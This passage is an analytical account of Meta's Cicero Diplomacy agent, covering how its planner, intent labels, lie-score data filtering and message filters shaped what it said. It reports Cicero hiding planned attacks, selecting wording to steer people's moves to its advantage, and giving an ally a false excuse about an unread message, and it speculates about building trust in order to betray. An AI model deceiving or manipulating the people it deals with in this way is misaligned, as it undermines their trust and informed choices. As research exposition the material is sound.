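The value function extended the planner's view beyond this single turn by estimating the final score from the resulting position. Suppose Cicero could capture a centre now or move to a position from which it would probably capture two later. If the value function gave the second position a higher expected final score, the planner could choose it without identifying the later captures. This let Cicero give up an immediate gain for a later one, although it had no stored plan to follow through. An expert who reviewed Diplodocus, which planned in a similar way, saw a weakness in this. The expert said that a version of the agent would signal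 an alliance and support its partner well, then apparently reconsider on the next turn before it had gained anything.

For dialogue, the horizon was the current turn. When Cicero scored a possible message $m$ to player $j$, it estimated

$$\sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid m)\,V_i(a_i,a_j)$$

where $\pi_j(a_j \mid m)$ is the predicted probability of the recipient's action after reading the message, $a_i$ is the action Cicero intended to take, and $V_i$ is Cicero's estimated final score after both players act, averaged over what the others might do. The message appears only in the prediction of this turn's orders. If an insult and a polite request would lead to the same orders, they get the same score.

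This prevented Cicero from investing in a reputation. Suppose that keeping a promise would lower its expected score by 0.01 this turn, but the resulting trust would raise it by 0.005 on each of the next four turns. Keeping the promise would gain 0.01 overall, but the planner would count only the immediate loss unless the later benefit was already apparent from the board and recent orders. The value function received recent orders, so it could learn that people often retaliate after an attack, but it could not distinguish an attack that broke a promise from one that followed an open threat.

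People sometimes keep promises with later turns in mind, and the anchor policy may have passed on some of this concern for reputation. But the policy had little weight in Cicero's choice of orders.

Cicero could still talk about the distant future. In a test game with one of the developers, Italy asked about long-term plans, and Cicero, playing Austria, encouraged it to consider a "lepanto", a seaborne attack on Turkey. The planner had not calculated that campaign. In blitz games, the planner supplied the orders used to write a message only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people supplied the orders for later turns, up to the next round of movement.

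In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that modelling the long-term effects of messages might let Cicero "deploy dialogue more strategically". Such modelling could make Cicero more reliable in the early years, when a promise that requires a sacrifice might earn several turns of cooperation. It could also give Cicero a reason to build up trust and then betray an ally in the last turn of 1908, when the ally would have no later turn in which to retaliate.

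## How intents turned a plan into messages

Cicero's planner produced orders and probabilities, and intents turned its plan into English messages for the people it negotiated with. In the talk *Training Language Models to Negotiate in the Game of Diplomacy*, Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, described the core of the approach as a method for linking language models to a planning module. The method relied on using games between people to teach the dialogue model which words go with which orders.

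### What an intent contains

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the set of actions that its sender and recipient will most likely take if nobody says anything more after the message arrives. The set covers the current turn through the next round of movement. An intent is therefore a forecast of orders, and it leaves out anything else the sender might want, such as to calm the reader down or to find out what a third player is planning.

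An intent lists orders for every unit belonging to either player, whatever the message is about. Brown and colleagues give an illustrative training example in which Turkey writes to Austria in autumn 1902, asking for support into the Ionian Sea because it can't have Italy in the Aegean. The intent contains nine orders for that turn, five Austrian and four Turkish. Two of them match the request. A Turkish fleet moves to the Ionian Sea, and an Austrian fleet in Greece supports it. Most of the others are for moves the message doesn't mention, including an Austrian attack on Rumania. The intent also has Austria building an army in Trieste that winter, and it gives both players' orders for spring 1903. It doesn't include Turkey's reason for asking, the Italian threat to the Aegean.

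### Labelling 12.9 million messages

The archive of human games contained messages and orders but no intents, so the developers had to automatically infer an intent for every message. The obvious choice was the orders the two players eventually submitted.

Labeling a message with the sender's real orders goes wrong when the sender is lying. In the rulebook's example, Russia promises Germany that it will leave Prussia, then orders its army to hold. With that order as the label, the dialogue model would learn that players who plan to stay in Prussia write that they are leaving.

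It also goes wrong when later messages change the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation in which England asks France whether it wants the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France says no, because its unit in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The final orders fit England's last message but not its opening question, which was about supporting a unit that stays in Belgium.

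The developers instead trained a network to predict orders from the board and the conversation, and used its predictions as labels. Like the network behind the anchor policy, it was a version of BART-large that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages. To label England's opening question, they cut the conversation off after that question, so France's refusal could not affect the prediction. They then added an invented message from each player to the other saying "I've entered those orders." With both players now appearing to agree to the support England had offered, the network predicted that the fleet in the North Sea would support the unit in Belgium, which would hold.

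When the network predicted the sender's orders, it received every message the sender had sent or received up to that point. For the recipient's orders, the only messages it received were those between the two players, which signalled that the recipient was coordinating with the sender and nobody else.

Because of the invented agreement, the labels differ slightly from the definition. If England makes an offer that France will almost certainly refuse, then without further talk France will most likely ignore it, but the label describes what would happen if France accepted. This is more useful for controlling a dialogue model, since a request should be labelled with the action it asks for, but the labels therefore reflect what players proposed more than what they were likely to do.

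Lies could still mislead the labelling network during its own training, because it learned from conversations and the real orders that followed them. The developers therefore removed the turns that looked most deceptive. They used an earlier dialogue model, trained without intents, to estimate how likely each player was to open the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". For a turn with position $s_t$ and dialogue $D_t$, the "lie score" was

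$$L(s_t,D_t)=\max_{i,j}\sum_{m\in M}P_{i\to j}(m\mid s_{t+1},D_t)$$

where $M$ is a set of such accusations and $P_{i\to j}(m\mid s_{t+1},D_t)$ is the probability that player $i$ sends accusation $m$ to player $j$, given the earlier conversation and the position after the orders. The pair with the highest total sets the score. The developers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

A turn gets a high score if the conversation and the new position make an accusation likely, even if the victim said nothing. The score will tend to miss lies that a victim would not notice, and it probably also catches some players who honestly changed their minds. Losing the turns where players changed their minds does little harm here, since they also pair a promise with orders that don't match it. The 5% is a cutoff the developers chose, not an estimate of how often people lie in Diplomacy.

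To test the labels, members of the team took 194 messages and wrote down the orders each one referred to. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" refers to the order sending the army in Munich to Burgundy. They then counted how often the network's prediction contained those orders.

| Labelling network | Predictions containing the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Starting from a model that had learned to write messages | 87% |
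| Adding the invented agreement | 93% |
| Removing the turns with the highest lie scores | 97% |

Errors fell from about 45 messages to about 6. Removing suspected lies accounts for about eight of the corrections, which is a small sample for judging that step. The test also covers only messages that refer to particular orders, and checks only those orders. It does not show how sensible the labels are for small talk, or whether the other seven orders in a case like Turkey's are right.

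### From label to control

The dialogue model learned from these labelled messages. Its input was a long text that contained the conversation, the board, recent orders, some information about the game and the players, and the label $z$. Its task was to predict the message that the person actually sent. If $x$ is the rest of the input and $y_k$ is the $k$-th fragment of the message, training minimised

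$$-\sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,z,\,y_{<k})$$

Training uses the ordinary language-model objective, with the intent label added to the input. The label comes to control what the model writes because it helps predict the message. Suppose that in 1,000 similar situations, 100 messages from England ask France for support into Belgium. A model trained without labels would learn to write such a request about 10% of the time. Now suppose that the label lists the French support for 97 of those 100 messages and for 53 messages about something else. Of the 150 messages with that label, 97 ask for the support, so the model learns to ask for it about 65% of the time when the label lists it. When the label doesn't list it, the rate is 3 out of 850, or less than 1%.

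During a game, the planner's orders take the place of the labels, and the dialogue model writes what people tended to write when the label showed those orders. Better labels give the orders more control over what the model writes. In the invented example, poor labels would pair only some of the requests for support with the matching order, so changing the label would have less effect on the text.

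Brown and colleagues use a simple identity to relate this to human conversation:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x)$$

The chance that a person writes message $y$ depends on which orders the person is likely to talk about, $P(z\mid x)$, and on how people talk about those orders, $P(y\mid x,z)$. Cicero learned how to talk about orders from the archive, but its planner strongly influenced which orders it talked about.

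The developers also controlled some other features of the messages through the model's input. They had sorted players into five bands by rating and included the band in the input. In games they always set it to the top band, roughly the best 20% of players, so that the model would imitate them. For Cicero's first message of a game, when there was no conversation to set a tone, they inserted two messages by Diplomacy experts as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, participants preferred the opening written with these examples in 73% of cases. The intent still determined which moves the opening was about.

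### How the planner chose what to ask for

Cicero's own half of the intent was the single action it currently meant to play, so that its messages would match its orders. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this choice maximises Cicero's honesty and ability to coordinate, but that a message to Germany, for example, could reveal that Cicero was about to attack Germany. Because people planning an attack seldom write openly about it to their target, a hostile intent could also be unlike anything in the dialogue model's training data, which could make the resulting text less reliable.

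For the recipient's half of the intent, the planner had to choose which action to propose. It had a predicted policy for the recipient and, for each of the recipient's possible actions, an estimate of Cicero's score if Cicero played its own intended action. If the planner had simply picked the action with the best score for Cicero, Cicero might have repeatedly asked people to surrender their centres.

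To prevent this, the developers used a second network, called the imitation intent model. Given the board and the conversation so far, it predicts the label of the next message a person would send, which amounts to estimating which orders people would be likely to talk about at that point. An action qualified only if its probability was at least one tenth of the highest probability in the planner's policy for the recipient, and at least one tenth of the highest in the imitation intent model. The planner then chose the qualifying action with the best expected score for Cicero.

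In an invented example, Cicero is playing France and intends to attack Burgundy from Marseilles. It is about to write to England, which has an army in Belgium.

| England's action | Planner's probability | Imitation intent model's probability | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold in Belgium | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Support the attack on Burgundy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Move to Holland, leaving Belgium empty | 0.04 | 0.10 | 26% |

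The planner's highest probability is 0.50, which puts its cutoff at 0.05. All three actions clear the other cutoff of 0.04. Moving to Holland would suit Cicero best, and people sometimes propose it, but the planner gives it a probability of 0.04, just below the planner's cutoff. Cicero therefore chooses between the first two actions and picks the support. The dialogue model then writes something like a request for help into Burgundy.

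The planner still assigns a higher probability to England holding. Cicero asks for the support because it would gain three percentage points if England agreed. In this step Cicero planned what to persuade people to do, and the two cutoffs limited it to requests the recipient might plausibly accept and a person might plausibly make.

Among actions above the cutoffs, Cicero chose without regard to how likely the recipient was to agree. If the move to Holland had a probability of 0.06 instead of 0.04, Cicero would request it, even though England would be eight times as likely to hold. The cutoff was also lower for players who were hard to predict, so Cicero could make bolder requests of them. If the most likely action had a probability of 0.30, an action would need only 0.03 to qualify.

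Because the planner used a range of anchor strengths, an action could meet its condition either because people might often play it in that situation or because it might be good for the recipient. Suppose the anchor policy gives 99% to Austria's usual action and 1% to another that would raise Austria's expected score by one percentage point. Without planning, the second action would be far below the cutoff. With the six standard values of $\lambda$, piKL raises its probability to about 21%, because the most score-seeking type of player almost always chooses it. That is well above the cutoff, which is a tenth of the usual action's 79%. Cicero could then suggest a move that few people in Austria's position would have thought of.

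The suggestion still had to be something people talk about, so Cicero would not propose an action that the imitation intent model gave almost no probability, however good it was for both sides. Brown and colleagues accepted this limit to keep the dialogue model to familiar kinds of suggestions. Occasionally no action met both conditions, and Cicero then used the imitation intent model's most likely action.

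In a Reddit question session in December 2022, a reader, ClayStep, and the developers' shared account, MetaAI_Official, discussed why Cicero's language model could suggest moves that people found good. The developers explained that the planner had found moves that were good for the player and supplied them in the intent. The suggestions did come from the planner, but the selection rule did not guarantee that they would help the recipient. If people often supported a neighbour out of habit, that support could qualify even when it lowered their own score, and Cicero would choose it if it raised Cicero's score.

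The conversation could also influence the plan. Before planning, Cicero drew one action for itself and one for the recipient from the imitation intent model and added them to the actions it was considering, so that the calculation included at least one action that fitted the conversation. The developers said in the same session that Cicero would evaluate an unexpected move proposed by a player and play it if it was good.

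The imitation intent model also filled in the intent's orders for later turns, taking the planned orders for the current turn as given. The developers thought careful planning mattered less for those turns because the future position was so uncertain.

Blitz games were too fast for Cicero to recalculate its intents after every message. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, so Cicero reused an intent for several messages in a row if nothing new had come in. If Germany sent a message while Cicero was writing to England, Cicero kept writing, so its message to England could be based on a slightly outdated plan.

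### One position, three intents

Bakhtin and colleagues show how the intent affects Cicero's messages by changing only the intent. In their example, Cicero plays England near the start of a game, and the dialogue model writes to France, Germany and Russia under three different plans.

| England's plan | To France | To Germany | To Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway without offending Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium, adding that France will fall | Mentions a chance at Belgium and a need for help into Denmark next year |
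| Convoy an army to Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces the convoy to Norway and the move to the Barents Sea | Asks if an English army in Norway would be a problem |
| Convoy an army to Norway and support France into Belgium, keeping Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Asks whether Germany will block Russia | Asks if an English army in Norway would be a problem |

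France gets a request, an open question or an offer, depending on the plan. The dialogue model learned from the labelled archive that people who plan a supported attack ask for help, and that people who plan to give support offer it. Nobody wrote rules for turning a supported attack into a polite request.

An intent leaves open which planned moves Cicero mentions. Its messages to Russia are identical under the second and third plans, although only the second includes a hostile move into the Barents Sea. Cicero asks Russia about Norway, which it intends to enter, but doesn't mention the fleet. It tells Germany, which has no reason to object, about both moves. This difference came from the dialogue model, which had learned to write like people, who rarely announce an attack to the victim. The planner did not choose what to hide from Russia, since an intent has no way to mark an order as secret.

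In another example, from the first plan, Cicero asks Germany to support the convoy and argues that, with Italy on the attack, France will fall. The planner chose the request, but the intent contained orders for England and Germany only, so the argument came from the dialogue model. Under the same plan, Cicero is also asking France to support the convoy.

### How much the intents improved the messages

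To measure the effect, the developers compared Cicero's dialogue model with two simpler versions. One had the board and other information about the game but no intents, and the other had only the conversation. Two expert Diplomacy players rated an unfiltered message from each model in 126 situations. They judged whether the message fit the position on the board, whether it fit the player's plan, and whether it was notably better than what an average person would write.

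| Model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% | 8.02 |
| With the board and game information | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% | 7.94 |
| With intents as well (Cicero) | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% | 7.70 |

The intents had the clearest effect on consistency with the plan, reducing the messages that did not fit it from 21 to 9 out of 126. Even the model given only the conversation did fairly well on this measure, probably because many messages are not specific enough to contradict a plan. Most of the improvement in consistency with the board came from giving the model the board.

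With intents, the gain in consistency with the plan was larger than chance would usually produce, based on a rough calculation that treats each model's ratings as a separate random sample. The gains in quality (10 more messages) and in consistency with the board (4 more) could be due to chance.

Both raters had co-written the *Science* paper. They did not know which model had written each message, which removes the most direct way of favouring Cicero, but they had picked the 126 situations themselves, choosing interesting ones from human games. A plan may matter more than usual in such situations, so the gain in an ordinary turn could be smaller.

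Perplexity measures how well a model predicts messages that people wrote in games it did not train on. A value of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely fragments of text at each step. Adding the intents lowered perplexity by 0.24, three times as much as adding the board and game information did. This result is less impressive because the labelling network had read each message before producing its label, so the label contained information about the message the model had to predict. The drop confirms that the dialogue model used the intents, which it had to do for the planner to control it, but it is not evidence that the messages were better.

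Answering another question on Reddit, MetaAI_Official called control through intents "critical to this research". The team had not tried a dialogue model without it in games against people, because they expected players to get frustrated and soon recognise the model as an AI. That expectation is reasonable given the ratings, but the ratings compare single messages, and a conversation may or may not recover from a bad one.

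### The richer intents that the team rejected

Bakhtin and colleagues considered putting more into an intent than two players' orders. The planner could also have chosen which orders a message should focus on, included third players' actions, or set a tone. They rejected these options because richer intents are harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to fall outside what the dialogue model learned in training.

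The intent behind Turkey's request for support into the Ionian Sea had nine orders for the current turn, but the message was about only two of them. To let the planner choose that focus, the developers would have needed a reliable way to mark the relevant orders for every message in the archive. The planner would then have had to pick from 511 combinations of the nine orders for one message to one player. Many combinations would have had few or no examples among human messages, and the dialogue model might have responded to them with nonsense.

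The planner had little basis for choosing a message's tone, because it counted only the message's effect on the current turn's orders, and much of the benefit of friendliness comes later in the game.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler intents limited Cicero's ability to reveal information strategically, ask questions or explain its actions. Cicero still did all of these things in its games, because people do them and the dialogue model imitated people, but Cicero did not plan them. For example, it could ask Russia how Germany was likely to open, but the planner had not determined that the answer would be useful.

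## How messages were filtered before sending

Giving the dialogue model an intent made its messages fit Cicero's plan more often, but the model still made mistakes. Brown and colleagues print an exchange from a test game in which Cicero, playing Austria, contradicted its own advice. It asked Italy, played by one of the developers, to move a unit from Venice to Piedmont and another from Apulia into Venice. Italy said it was planning to. Later Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there. Italy protested that Cicero had suggested the move, then confirmed that Venice would hold, and Cicero replied that all was well.

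An intent could not prevent this, because it contained only the current plan, not earlier advice. If the planner had since chosen a different move for Italy, the second message may even have matched the newer intent. The dialogue model received the earlier conversation but often contradicted it. It also mentioned moves that had never happened and proposed impossible ones.

Experts rated 126 unfiltered messages and found that 9 did not fit the plan and 16 did not fit the board. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so at those rates a typical game would have contained about the same number of each, though the rates may be high for ordinary turns. Cicero could lose an ally by sending a nonsensical message, and one such message could lead to more because the dialogue model tended to imitate its own earlier messages.

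Experts rated messages from Cicero's dialogue model before filtering and found about 10% inconsistent with the plan or the board. Jonathan Gratch, a researcher outside the team quoted in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, thought this suggested that Cicero was "saying a lot of crap". The messages players read were better, because they had been filtered.

The dialogue model picked each fragment of text at random from the most likely options, which together made up 90% of the probability, so it could produce different candidates for the same message and the filters could choose between them. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, cites this filtering in an essay on Cicero as one way the system works differently from a human player.

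### Detecting nonsense

The main check used 16 classifiers, each a network that estimated the probability that a candidate message was nonsense. Training them required many examples of bad messages, which the developers made from the archive of human games.

| How the developers made bad examples | Mistake they had in mind | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a name with another, such as Paris with Picardy | Wrong place or power | 3 |
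| Deleted one to three earlier messages from the conversation | Replies that don't follow | 1 |
| Blanked out half the words and had a model fill them in without seeing the context | Plausible but wrong details | 8 |
| Had a weak model write a message from a short stretch of conversation | Messages that ignore the board | 1 |
| Had a weak model continue from a phrase such as "because" | Poor explanations | 1 |
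| Filled in blanks in messages containing numbers | Counts that are off by one or two | 1 |
| Filled in blanks in messages containing words such as "can't" | Confused negatives | 1 |

Each classifier learned to tell real human messages from the bad ones. Classifiers trained on the same kind of error still differed in how much of the board, the orders and the conversation they received, or in the random seed. Cicero rejected a candidate message if any of the 16 classifiers gave it a probability of being nonsense above that classifier's threshold.

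The developers set the thresholds using 1,448 messages from Cicero's development games, 348 of which experts had labelled as nonsense. With the chosen settings, the classifiers caught 90.2% of the nonsense but rejected 63.19% of all the messages. These figures imply that they rejected about 314 nonsensical messages and 601 sensible ones, or more than half of the sensible messages. Nonsense made up 24% of the messages before filtering and about 6% of those that passed.

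Thresholds usually perform best on the data used to choose them. Brown and colleagues report in *Science* that the classifiers caught 83% of the 96 nonsensical messages in a separate set of 362 messages. About 16 therefore got through.

In live games, the classifiers together rejected about 53% of candidate messages, although none of them rejected more than 20% on its own. The dialogue model therefore had to write about two candidates for each one that passed. Rejecting a sensible candidate did little harm if another was quickly available, so the developers could make the filters this strict.

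Strict filtering could have made Cicero's messages dull, because a detailed plan has many more chances to contain an error than a message such as "ok". In the developers' test messages, filtering reduced the median length by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. Most of the classifiers trained on filled-in blanks had no visible effect on length or on how often messages mentioned places, units and numbers. A simpler filter, which rejected any message containing a very unlikely word fragment, made the remaining messages shorter and less specific when the developers set it to catch most of the nonsense.

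### Checking messages against the plan

A sensible message could still contradict Cicero's intended action. To detect this, the developers used a network that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation. It estimated the probability of Cicero's intended action with and without the candidate message added to the conversation. For example, if Cicero meant to attack Burgundy and the message promised to stay out, the estimate would drop. Cicero rejected a message if the change was below −0.005. If that number is a plain difference in probability, this means a drop of more than half a percentage point.

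The developers calibrated this check on 1,013 messages from five games with an early version of Cicero. Experts had found that 20 of the messages contradicted their intents. The check caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected about 238 of the other messages (24%), so only about one rejected message in twenty was a real contradiction. The 65% is a rough estimate, because one message more or less would change it by five points. In live games, the check rejected 18.78% of candidates.

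A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five self-play games agreed that most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions. Many were bad in some other way or were "generic waffle", and the expert thought the dialogue was better without them. In the Reddit session, MetaAI_Official said this model removed "the most egregious cases" of messages that didn't match Cicero's intended action. That description is fair, since the check missed 7 out of 20.

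The check covered only Cicero's own orders for the current turn. It did not compare the candidate message with Cicero's earlier advice or test the moves it suggested for the recipient. The Venice message was about Italy's moves, so if any filter was going to stop that message, it would have been the nonsense classifiers.

### Word lists and simple rules

The archive contains many insults, and the dialogue model could reproduce them in response to provocative messages. Ready-made detectors of abusive language were unsuitable because they would flag ordinary Diplomacy questions such as "Why did you stab me?" The developers started from a public list of offensive words and added hostile phrases from the archive. They also prompted the dialogue model with openings such as "He's such a..." after an aggressive message and blocked the insults it produced.

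Other rules stopped Cicero from sending the same message twice in a turn. Short, dull messages tended to lead to more of the same, so Cicero could not open a conversation in a turn with a message of fewer than 20 characters, or send two that short in a row to the same player. A list of about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", blocked talk about a personal life that Cicero did not have and about games it had no information on. Cicero also rejected messages that contained web addresses, email addresses or common first names, or that imitated the website's automatic notices.

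Brown and colleagues applied these rules to 1,330 unfiltered messages generated from positions in Cicero's first 15 official games, and about 85% passed every rule. The rule on short messages rejected 133, and the rule on repetition rejected 51. Ten messages contained ungrounded personal talk, and four were rude or offensive.

Word lists do not catch subtler problems. The dialogue model often called other players "he" when their gender was unknown, a pattern it learned from the archive, where 75% of the pronouns the developers counted were masculine and 1% were feminine. The developers noted this as a possible harm but did not describe a filter for it.

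### When to write, and to whom

Cicero first had to decide whether to send a message. A player who seldom writes gains few allies, but sending too many messages can make a language model produce nonsense, and unnatural timing can reveal that it is a machine. The developers trained a message scheduler on the archive to predict how long a player would wait before writing to each of the others, or whether the player would write to them again that turn.

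The scheduler often chose times too close to a turn's deadline to allow a reply, or even after it, probably because the archive did not record when turns began and ended. In games, the developers therefore used only its prediction of whether a person would write. If it predicted a message, Cicero sent one after 15 seconds or as soon as it had finished planning and writing, whichever was later. Cicero replied to an incoming message unless the scheduler put the probability of silence at 75% or more. This rule agreed with human judgement in 92% of 59 test cases, although the developers had used the same cases to choose the 75% threshold.

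A scheduler that imitates the average player is too quiet for good play. The top 5% of players in the archive sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average. The scheduler also did not receive Cicero's intents, so it could stay silent when a plan depended on somebody's help. The developers added two rules to make up for this:

- In the first two game years, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn.
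- In any turn, it tried to write to a player if its first intent had one of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent.

After the first two years, the second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns, but it accounted for less than about 16% of the messages.

Five-minute turns also made some timing problems easier. In the Reddit session, the team said that in a slower format, an AI that answered within five minutes at any hour of the day "would not feel right at all".

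### Selecting wording by its predicted effect

The remaining filter dealt with messages that made sense and matched the plan but would harm Cicero if sent. Such a message could reveal a planned attack to its target, because the intent contained Cicero's real orders. In a lecture recorded as Stanford's *Strategic Games*, Noam Brown, one of the developers, showed an early test in which Cicero, playing England, told France that it had hostile intentions and that France must be wiped from the board.

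The dialogue model generated eight candidate messages, and the value-based filter used the planner to predict the effect of each. The system added the candidate to the conversation and used the imitation network to compute a new anchor policy. It then ran piKL again for Cicero and the recipient to predict the recipient's orders. The candidate's value was the expected score of Cicero's intended action against those predicted orders. The recipient's predicted policy could not adjust to the specific action Cicero had chosen, since the real recipient would not know it.

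The filter applied only if the highest of the eight values was at least 0.007 above the lowest, or at least 1.1 times as high. A gap of 0.007 is about 5% of an average player's score. The ratio was easier to meet when Cicero was doing badly, with an expected score below 0.07. The developers chose these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it did, Cicero discarded the three candidates with the lowest values and picked one of the other five at random.

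In an invented example, Cicero is playing France and plans to attack Burgundy, which Germany can defend from Munich. Cicero's expected score from the attack is 0.240 if Germany does not defend and 0.200 if it does.

| Candidate message to Germany | Predicted chance that Germany defends | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the attack | 90% | 0.204 | Discarded |
| Complains that Germany is too strong | 75% | 0.210 | Discarded |
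| Asks what the army in Munich will do | 50% | 0.220 | Discarded |
| Asks about Russia's plans | 40% | 0.224 | Kept |
| Comments on England's last move | 40% | 0.224 | Kept |
| Wishes Germany luck | 35% | 0.226 | Kept |
| Warns of a Russian attack on Berlin | 25% | 0.230 | Kept |
| Suggests using the Munich army against Austria | 20% | 0.232 | Kept |

The values differ by 0.028, so the filter applies. The announcement is an obvious blunder, but Cicero also drops an innocent question because it would draw Germany's attention to Munich.

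A promise to leave Burgundy alone might score well here, but it would make the attack look less likely, so it might fail the check against the plan. One filter worked against announcing the attack and the other against false promises, so the messages most likely to pass were about something else. Brown said in the lecture that the team wanted Cicero to send something bland, or nothing, to a player it was about to attack, and not necessarily an outright lie. That still hides the attack from its target, which some would call deception.

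To test the filter, Diplomacy experts compared messages it kept with messages it discarded in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, a result that chance alone would rarely produce. The test did not measure whether people who read the messages did what the planner predicted.

Unlike the dialogue model's training, the value-based filter compared different messages to the same person and favoured those it predicted would change that person's orders to Cicero's advantage. Brown and colleagues describe its assumption as "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". A message could gain value only by changing what the recipient was likely to do, given what the recipient would now expect from Cicero. Friendly wording did not add value merely because friendly players in the archive tended to do well. Requests for an obviously bad move also added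 little, because piKL predicted that the recipient would refuse.

Meta AI lists "maximize value" among the purposes of the filters, but discarding the worst candidates is a much weaker rule than picking the best. If Cicero picked at random from eight messages, each would have a one-in-eight chance of being sent. Discarding the worst three would raise the chance for each of the others to one in five. Under a rule of picking the best, Cicero would always send the message with the highest value.

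The difference between picking the best candidate and discarding the worst ones grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the dialogue model writes one unusually manipulative message in every 1,000 candidates, and that this message always gets the highest value. If Cicero picked the best of eight candidates, it would send such a message about 8 times in 1,000. If it picked the best of 1,000, it would send one 63% of the time. If it discarded the bottom three eighths and chose at random from the rest, it would send one at most 1.6 times in 1,000, however many candidates there were.

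The weaker rule is also less affected by prediction errors. A message can get the highest value because it would persuade the reader, or because the imitation network overestimates its effect. Russia's false thank-you to England had already led that network to a wrong prediction, and the network might also have overrated a false thank-you from Cicero. Picking the best candidate would favour overrated messages. The developers' stated reason was more practical: they wanted to prevent the largest blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

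The planner did pick the best option one step earlier, when it chose among plausible requests.

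## How well Cicero played and how much its words contributed

Cicero's developers tested the complete system against human players in 40 games of the blitz league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The games took 72 hours in all, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report that its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents.

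The second number follows from the first, since the scores in a game always add up to 100%. An equal share, 14.3%, is a more useful comparison, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

### The league table

Brown and colleagues rank all 83 players in these games by average score, with Cicero tenth. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, so one good result was enough to put them there. Cicero was fourth among the 46 participants who played more than one game, in the top tenth. Among the 19 who played at least five, it was second, behind a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games.

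Diplomacy scores vary a lot from game to game. In the no-press tournament with Diplodocus, the standard errors were three to four points over 50 games. If blitz league scores varied about as much, luck is unlikely to explain Cicero's lead over an equal share, but it could easily explain the nine-point gap between Cicero and the person who played 11 games.

The ranking also slightly favours Cicero, because everyone else's average comes from games against Cicero, which never played against itself. A person of the same strength would have faced harder opposition on average and probably ranked a little lower.

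Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league. The organisers ranked the 21 participants, who could each play up to six games, by the average of their best three. Only six participants played at least five games. This ranking favours people who play more games, because they can discard more bad results, so the win adds little to the evidence from all 40 games.

Cicero's opponents were whoever played in the league, and they varied widely. Fourteen scored nothing, thirteen of whom played only one game. Beating this field by a wide margin is good evidence that Cicero was a strong player by the league's standards, but it does not establish that Cicero was better than the best human players. Bakhtin and colleagues claim only "strong human-level performance". The five-minute turns may have suited Cicero, which ran six conversations at once on separate machines. Bakhtin and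 colleagues expect longer negotiation periods to be harder for an AI, because people then discuss their plans in more detail.

The league result also doesn't show how much of Cicero's score came from talking. In games against people where nobody could talk, the two Diplodocus agents averaged about the same score as Cicero did in the league. The scores are not directly comparable because the players and games were different, but they show that good moves alone can earn a score like Cicero's when everyone is silent. A silent player among people who talk would probably do worse, since the others could arrange support with each other.

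### Coordination with people

Counting how often players' orders fit together is one way to look for the effect of talk. For each turn of the league games, Brown and colleagues worked out which orders Cicero would have given before any conversation that turn. They did the same for Diplodocus, which ignores messages, and compared both sets of orders with those Cicero actually gave.

| Source of the orders | Supports for other players' units | Supports that changed the outcome | Supports for a move that was actually played |
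|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, after talking | 6.88 | 1.48 | 2.60 |
| Cicero, at the start of the turn | 5.78 | 1.10 | 2.08 |
| Diplodocus | 7.38 | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| Human players in the same games | 6.92 | 1.72 | 3.51 |

The numbers are averages per game. The last two columns count support both given and received. A support changed the outcome if the result would have been different had the supporting unit held its place.

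Diplodocus offered the most support, but much of it was for moves that the other player did not make. Talking with other players gave Cicero about a quarter more supports that matched a real move, or roughly one extra every two games. Cicero still had 26% fewer of these than the people it played with. Its planner was better than most people at choosing moves, judging by the scores, but people were better at arranging joint attacks.

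This comparison mainly measures how well Cicero adapted to what others told it. The other players' orders, which already reflect their conversations with Cicero, stay the same whichever set of Cicero's orders is used. Suppose Cicero planned from the start to move into Bulgaria and then persuaded Austria to support the move. Austria's support would count equally for Cicero's orders from before and after the conversation, even though the conversation produced it. The comparison could therefore miss much of what Cicero gained by persuading people. It also doesn't measure how much intents contributed, since Cicero had them throughout.

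Some anecdotal evidence suggests that particular messages helped. In *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra recalls that Cicero would sometimes stop answering an ally whose proposal did not suit it, make its preferred move, and apologise at the start of the next turn for not having seen the message in time. Players often accepted this and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero did not use the excuse on them repeatedly.

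### Simulated games with parts removed

Brown and colleagues measured what each part of Cicero contributed by playing one altered version at a time against six copies of another program, either Cicero itself or an imitation agent that copied human moves and messages. They ran 280 games for each pairing, 40 with each power. An equal share among the seven players is again 14.3%.

| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
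|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Without intents or any filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Without the nonsense filters | 35.8% | |
| Sending no messages | 13.7% | |
| Sending no messages and ignoring those received | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| More talkative | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| More talkative, without intents or any filters | 52.0% | |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| More talkative imitation agent | 23.6% | 4.8% |

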